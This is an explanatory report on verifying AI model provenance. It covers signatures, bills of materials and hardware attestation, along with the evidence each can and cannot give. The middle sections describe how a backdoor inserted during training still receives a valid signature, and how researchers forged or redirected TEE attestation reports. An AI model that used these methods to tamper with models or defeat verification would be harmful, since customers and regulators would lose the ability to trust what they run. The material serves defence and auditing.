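A customer can rely on a fingerprint sent with each response only if evidence links it to the software that produced the response. Signed records provide some of that evidence by linking a model to its data, code and training run. They cost little and expose any change to a file after signing. But they are only as reliable as whoever signs them, so chip makers now sell processors that can produce such signatures.

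### Hashes, signatures and signed statements

SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. If one weight in the file changes from 0.91 to 0.93, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash.

A signature shows who vouched for a hash. RSA, a common signing method, relies on remainders after division. Suppose the publisher keeps the number 7 secret, makes 3 and 33 public, and wants to sign a file whose hash is 4.

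1. The publisher calculates 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
2. A user calculates 16^3 = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
3. The user hashes the downloaded file. If the result is also 4, the signature is valid. An altered file with a hash of 5 would fail.

Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and use that to work out the secret number. Real keys use a number of 600 digits or more, which nobody can split with today's computers.

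A model usually consists of many files, so the Model Signing specification from OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, puts one signature on a list of all the files' hashes. Publishers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to the signer's login. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore signatures also go into a public log. A company can search that log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

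Publishers can also sign a provenance statement, for example that a checkpoint with a certain hash came from certain code and data. The open-source framework in-toto gives these statements a standard form. Each one lists the hashes of a step's inputs and outputs, and a verifier checks that the output of one step is the input of the next. If a data vendor delivered one file and the developer trained on another, the hashes will differ at that point. Another framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades how hard the statements are to fake. At its first level, a statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service must sign it, and at the third, the service must also keep its signing key away from the code it is building.

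### One model and its records

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model to answer customers' questions. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six things the company should record about the training: the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the hardware, and the times and logs of the run. It lists six more for the release: the file's identity, its format, any code inside it, malware scan results, basic test results, and the permissions the model needs. The table covers the model's path from its data to the servers.

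| Record | What the company signs | What a mismatch can expose | What can still be wrong if everything matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Each dataset's hash and version | A vendor's unannounced change | Poison that was in the data from the start |
| Code | The commit, which identifies one exact version of the scripts | An edit after review | A reward that favours goblins |
| Container image | The image's hash and its library versions | A replaced package | A package that was already malicious |
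| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and seeds | An undisclosed change | A poor choice of settings |
| Output checkpoint | The hash of the weights | A swapped file | Tampering before the hash |
| Served copy | The hash of the file the servers load | An old or unapproved version | Changes to the weights in memory |

Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that checks these records before a model enters a company's systems, then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the file and lists what is missing. Their position paper includes a plan for measuring the gate's speed and coverage but no results yet.

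### The cost of a record

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) collects such records in one machine-readable document. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype platform that trains a model and writes the AI BOM automatically. Users upload their data, model and settings but cannot run their own programs on the platform. It hashes all inputs and outputs and signs the result, so users cannot misreport which files they used, as they could if they wrote the document by hand.

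In their tests, training for five passes through the data took 13.1 seconds and producing the signed record took 0.39 seconds, an overhead of 3%. For 100 passes, training took 230.8 seconds and the record took 0.38 seconds, an overhead of less than 0.2%. The models were small, and hashing takes longer for larger files, but large models also train for weeks or months, so the overhead should remain small.

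The greater drawback is that the prototype supports only a few approved kinds of training with one framework, TensorFlow. Researchers at a leading laboratory constantly write new training code. If a platform let them run it freely, it would lose the control that makes its records trustworthy.

### How many models have records

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when authors upload them.

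Elsewhere, even unsigned records are scarce. Of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6% have a record of the model they are based on and 7.1% have a record of their training datasets, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Many of these models are probably experiments that nobody uses, since only 7.7% have received at least one "like", but popular models have gaps in their records too.

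*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a format for running quantised models on personal computers. A developer may sign the original weights, but most users of these repositories run a quantised copy that someone else made. To check that copy, an outsider would have to repeat the quantisation and get the same file. None of the 198 repositories included all the information needed to do so. One reason is that GGUF has no field for the compiler or its settings.

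Little information is missing. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantised files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they could reproduce none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. When they also specified how the compiler rounds a × b + c and exactly how the publisher had quantised each table of weights, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another. Fixing the compiler setting made the output identical on every machine they tested and raised the model's prediction error by only 0.06%. An exact check is therefore already practical for quantisation.

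Publishers also tend to sign too few files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and settings. An attacker can change those to alter the model's behaviour without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would stop this attack.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

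Someone who makes a backdoored quantised copy can sign it, and the signature will be valid. An honest developer can also validly sign a backdoored model if an attacker inserted the backdoor during training. For example, the attacker might control the cluster that trains the two-weight model, in which the second weight, v, matters only when a trigger is present.

1. The platform hashes the data, the code and the container image. All of them match the approved versions.
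2. During training, the attacker uses a corrupted GPU driver, which is outside the container, to set v to 7.
3. The platform hashes the finished checkpoint and signs a statement that the approved data and code produced it.
4. A customer checks the signature and all the hashes, and finds nothing wrong.

The result is a false statement with a genuine signature. Keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key, prevents theft but doesn't help here, because the device signs whatever hash the platform sends it. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that someone who broke out of their platform's containers could corrupt the training, and that poisoned data in a valid format would pass their checks.

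With signing, customers therefore trust whoever attests to the model rather than the model itself. This is useful because a customer who can't inspect 35 billion weights may still be able to judge whether a company runs its machines securely. But it also concentrates risk, because one compromised platform can sign false records for every model it trains. Customers can avoid relying on the platform if someone repeats the training exactly or the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof, though both take far more computation than a signature.

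### Measure, sign, verify

Confidential computing moves the trust again, from the company that runs a machine to the company that made its processor. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine, so that even the server's administrator should be unable to read or change it. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The protected machine can also prove to a distant customer what it is running, a process called remote attestation:

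1. Measure. When the protected machine starts, trusted firmware hashes its initial contents.
2. Sign. On request, the processor signs this measurement with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. Verify. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one for the approved software.

In the two-weight example, the GPU driver would run inside the protected machine, where the attacker could not change it from outside. Even then, the measurement would show which software started, but not whether it was sound.

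GPUs can also support hardware attestation. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA shipped the H100, which has a confidential mode, in 2023, and Google announced protected clusters of H100s for training and inference in May 2025. This doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model on such a cluster.

Much of the overhead comes from encrypting data on its way into and out of the GPU. When a model answers questions, its weights usually enter the GPU once, and after that mostly text goes in and out. A request of 2,000 tokens takes up about 8 kilobytes, so encrypting it should add very little overhead. Training on thousands of GPUs is more demanding because the GPUs exchange gradients every few seconds, and each transfer needs protection.

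### Hashing weights on the GPU

The initial measurement doesn't necessarily cover weights that the software loads later. Those need a separate hash, which the CPU normally computes before the weights go to the GPU. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that an attacker could change the weights between the check and their use, and that hashing 100 gigabytes this way can take several minutes. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU instead.

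Their method uses a Merkle tree. The software splits the file into chunks, hashes each chunk, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. A GPU can hash many chunks at once. If one of 1,024 chunks changes, the software has to rehash only that chunk and the ten pairs above it in the tree. This saves a lot of work when a developer adds a small set of new weights and leaves the rest alone, but almost none after ordinary fine-tuning, which changes weights in nearly every chunk.

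Spoczynski and Melara say that using the GPU cuts the time to hash a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. The GPU time is plausible, since the connection they describe carries 32 gigabytes per second and would deliver the model in about three seconds. Their starting figure of minutes may be too high, because they estimate elsewhere that an ordinary processor would take 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Protecting the hashing program itself would require an Intel feature that extends TDX to the GPU, which they treat as a future capability.

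### Attacks on the attestation

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the protection this approach depends on. Most of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, according to *TEE.fail*, a summary of their attack, which was disclosed in October 2025. Intel's memory encryption always scrambles the same value in the same place the same way, so the researchers watched for repeated patterns and recovered a key that Intel's attestation depends on. With it they could sign a false report for any machine, including one with no protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and so passed the check while running GPU work unprotected.

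TEE.fail only reads memory. An earlier device, Battering RAM, could interfere with memory, but only the older DDR4 type. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a device built from $159 of parts can interfere with the DDR5 memory in current servers. The processor can check that a piece of memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. The device makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor goes on using old data. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to replace the measurement of a machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report for the false measurement. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install the device.

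*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that redirects the security processor's memory traffic during startup, so that important protections are never set up. Someone who controls the server can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

A genuine report can also mislead a customer about which machine they have reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which examined seven ways to tie a report to an internet connection. None prevented an attacker from showing the customer a legitimate server's report while diverting the customer's data to a compromised machine. The affected products include the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

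In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because it also considers them out of scope. According to SecurityWeek, both companies had responded similarly to Battering RAM. *Mior* needs no physical access, so their exclusion of physical attacks doesn't apply to it.

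The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud provider to guard its buildings. It is much less helpful to a regulator or rival who wants to check a developer's claims about its own training, because the developer has unlimited physical access to the machines and may have a motive to fake the report. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from processors known to be in secure locations, but the regulator or rival would then also have to trust whoever guards the building.

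These are all demonstrations by researchers. Attestation still makes tampering considerably harder for an intruder who has only remote access, but it is weakest against the machine's owner.

### Recording every training step

Signing only the final checkpoint leaves no evidence of what happened earlier in the run. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full audit trail might include the weights, gradients, settings, seeds and data for every step, but warn that it would probably create major storage bottlenecks.

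For a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 2 terabytes, so saving them at each of a million steps would take 2 exabytes, or 2 million terabytes. At six seconds per step, the cluster would have to write more than 300 gigabytes per second for about 70 days. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's running averages and more precise copies of the weights. With a common optimiser, these bring the total to around 12 bytes per parameter, six times the size of the weights alone.

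Developers can save far less if an auditor is willing to repeat some of the training. The table counts only the weights.

| What the developer keeps | Storage for a million steps | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights at every step | 2 exabytes | Inspect any step directly |
| The weights at every 100th step | 20 petabytes | Reach any step by repeating at most 99 others |
| The weights at every 10,000th step | 200 terabytes | Reach any step by repeating at most 9,999 others |
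| Only a hash of every step | 32 megabytes | Check a repeated step against the original |

For OPEN-1B, Gensyn published both the hashes and every 100th checkpoint. The training data need not add much storage, because the developer already has it and can record its order with a seed. A Merkle tree would make the hashing quick by splitting it across GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs, each would hash only 200 megabytes of the 2 terabytes per step. Storing identical chunks only once, as Spoczynski and Melara suggest for collections of related models, would save little space here because nearly every weight changes at each step.

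An auditor can check a step's hash only by repeating the step, which requires deterministic training. Even if no one repeats the step, publishing each hash as training proceeds stops a developer from later replacing the history with a cleaner one.

### What official texts ask for

The most detailed official advice on AI supply chains comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with agencies from seven other countries, including the US and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to require and maintain bills of materials for both AI and ordinary software, keep a register of approved model versions, and use signed drivers and firmware.

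The guidance recommends reproducible builds for models too. These are feasible for a step such as quantisation, as Liu and Tsai showed, but not for training most current models.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. The article doesn't specify signatures, bills of materials or attestation. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Vandendriessche and colleagues argue that an AI BOM could help providers document their compliance with the Act.

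The US standards agency NIST publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning, which the Australian guidance uses to label its risks. In August 2025 NIST also proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to also write voluntary standards for protecting models throughout development. They say that a report from the research institute RAND defines levels of protection against theft of a model's weights, but that no equivalent exists for tampering. SLSA has levels for software builds, but Tan and colleagues note that it mostly doesn't cover where a model's data came from or how the model changed afterwards.
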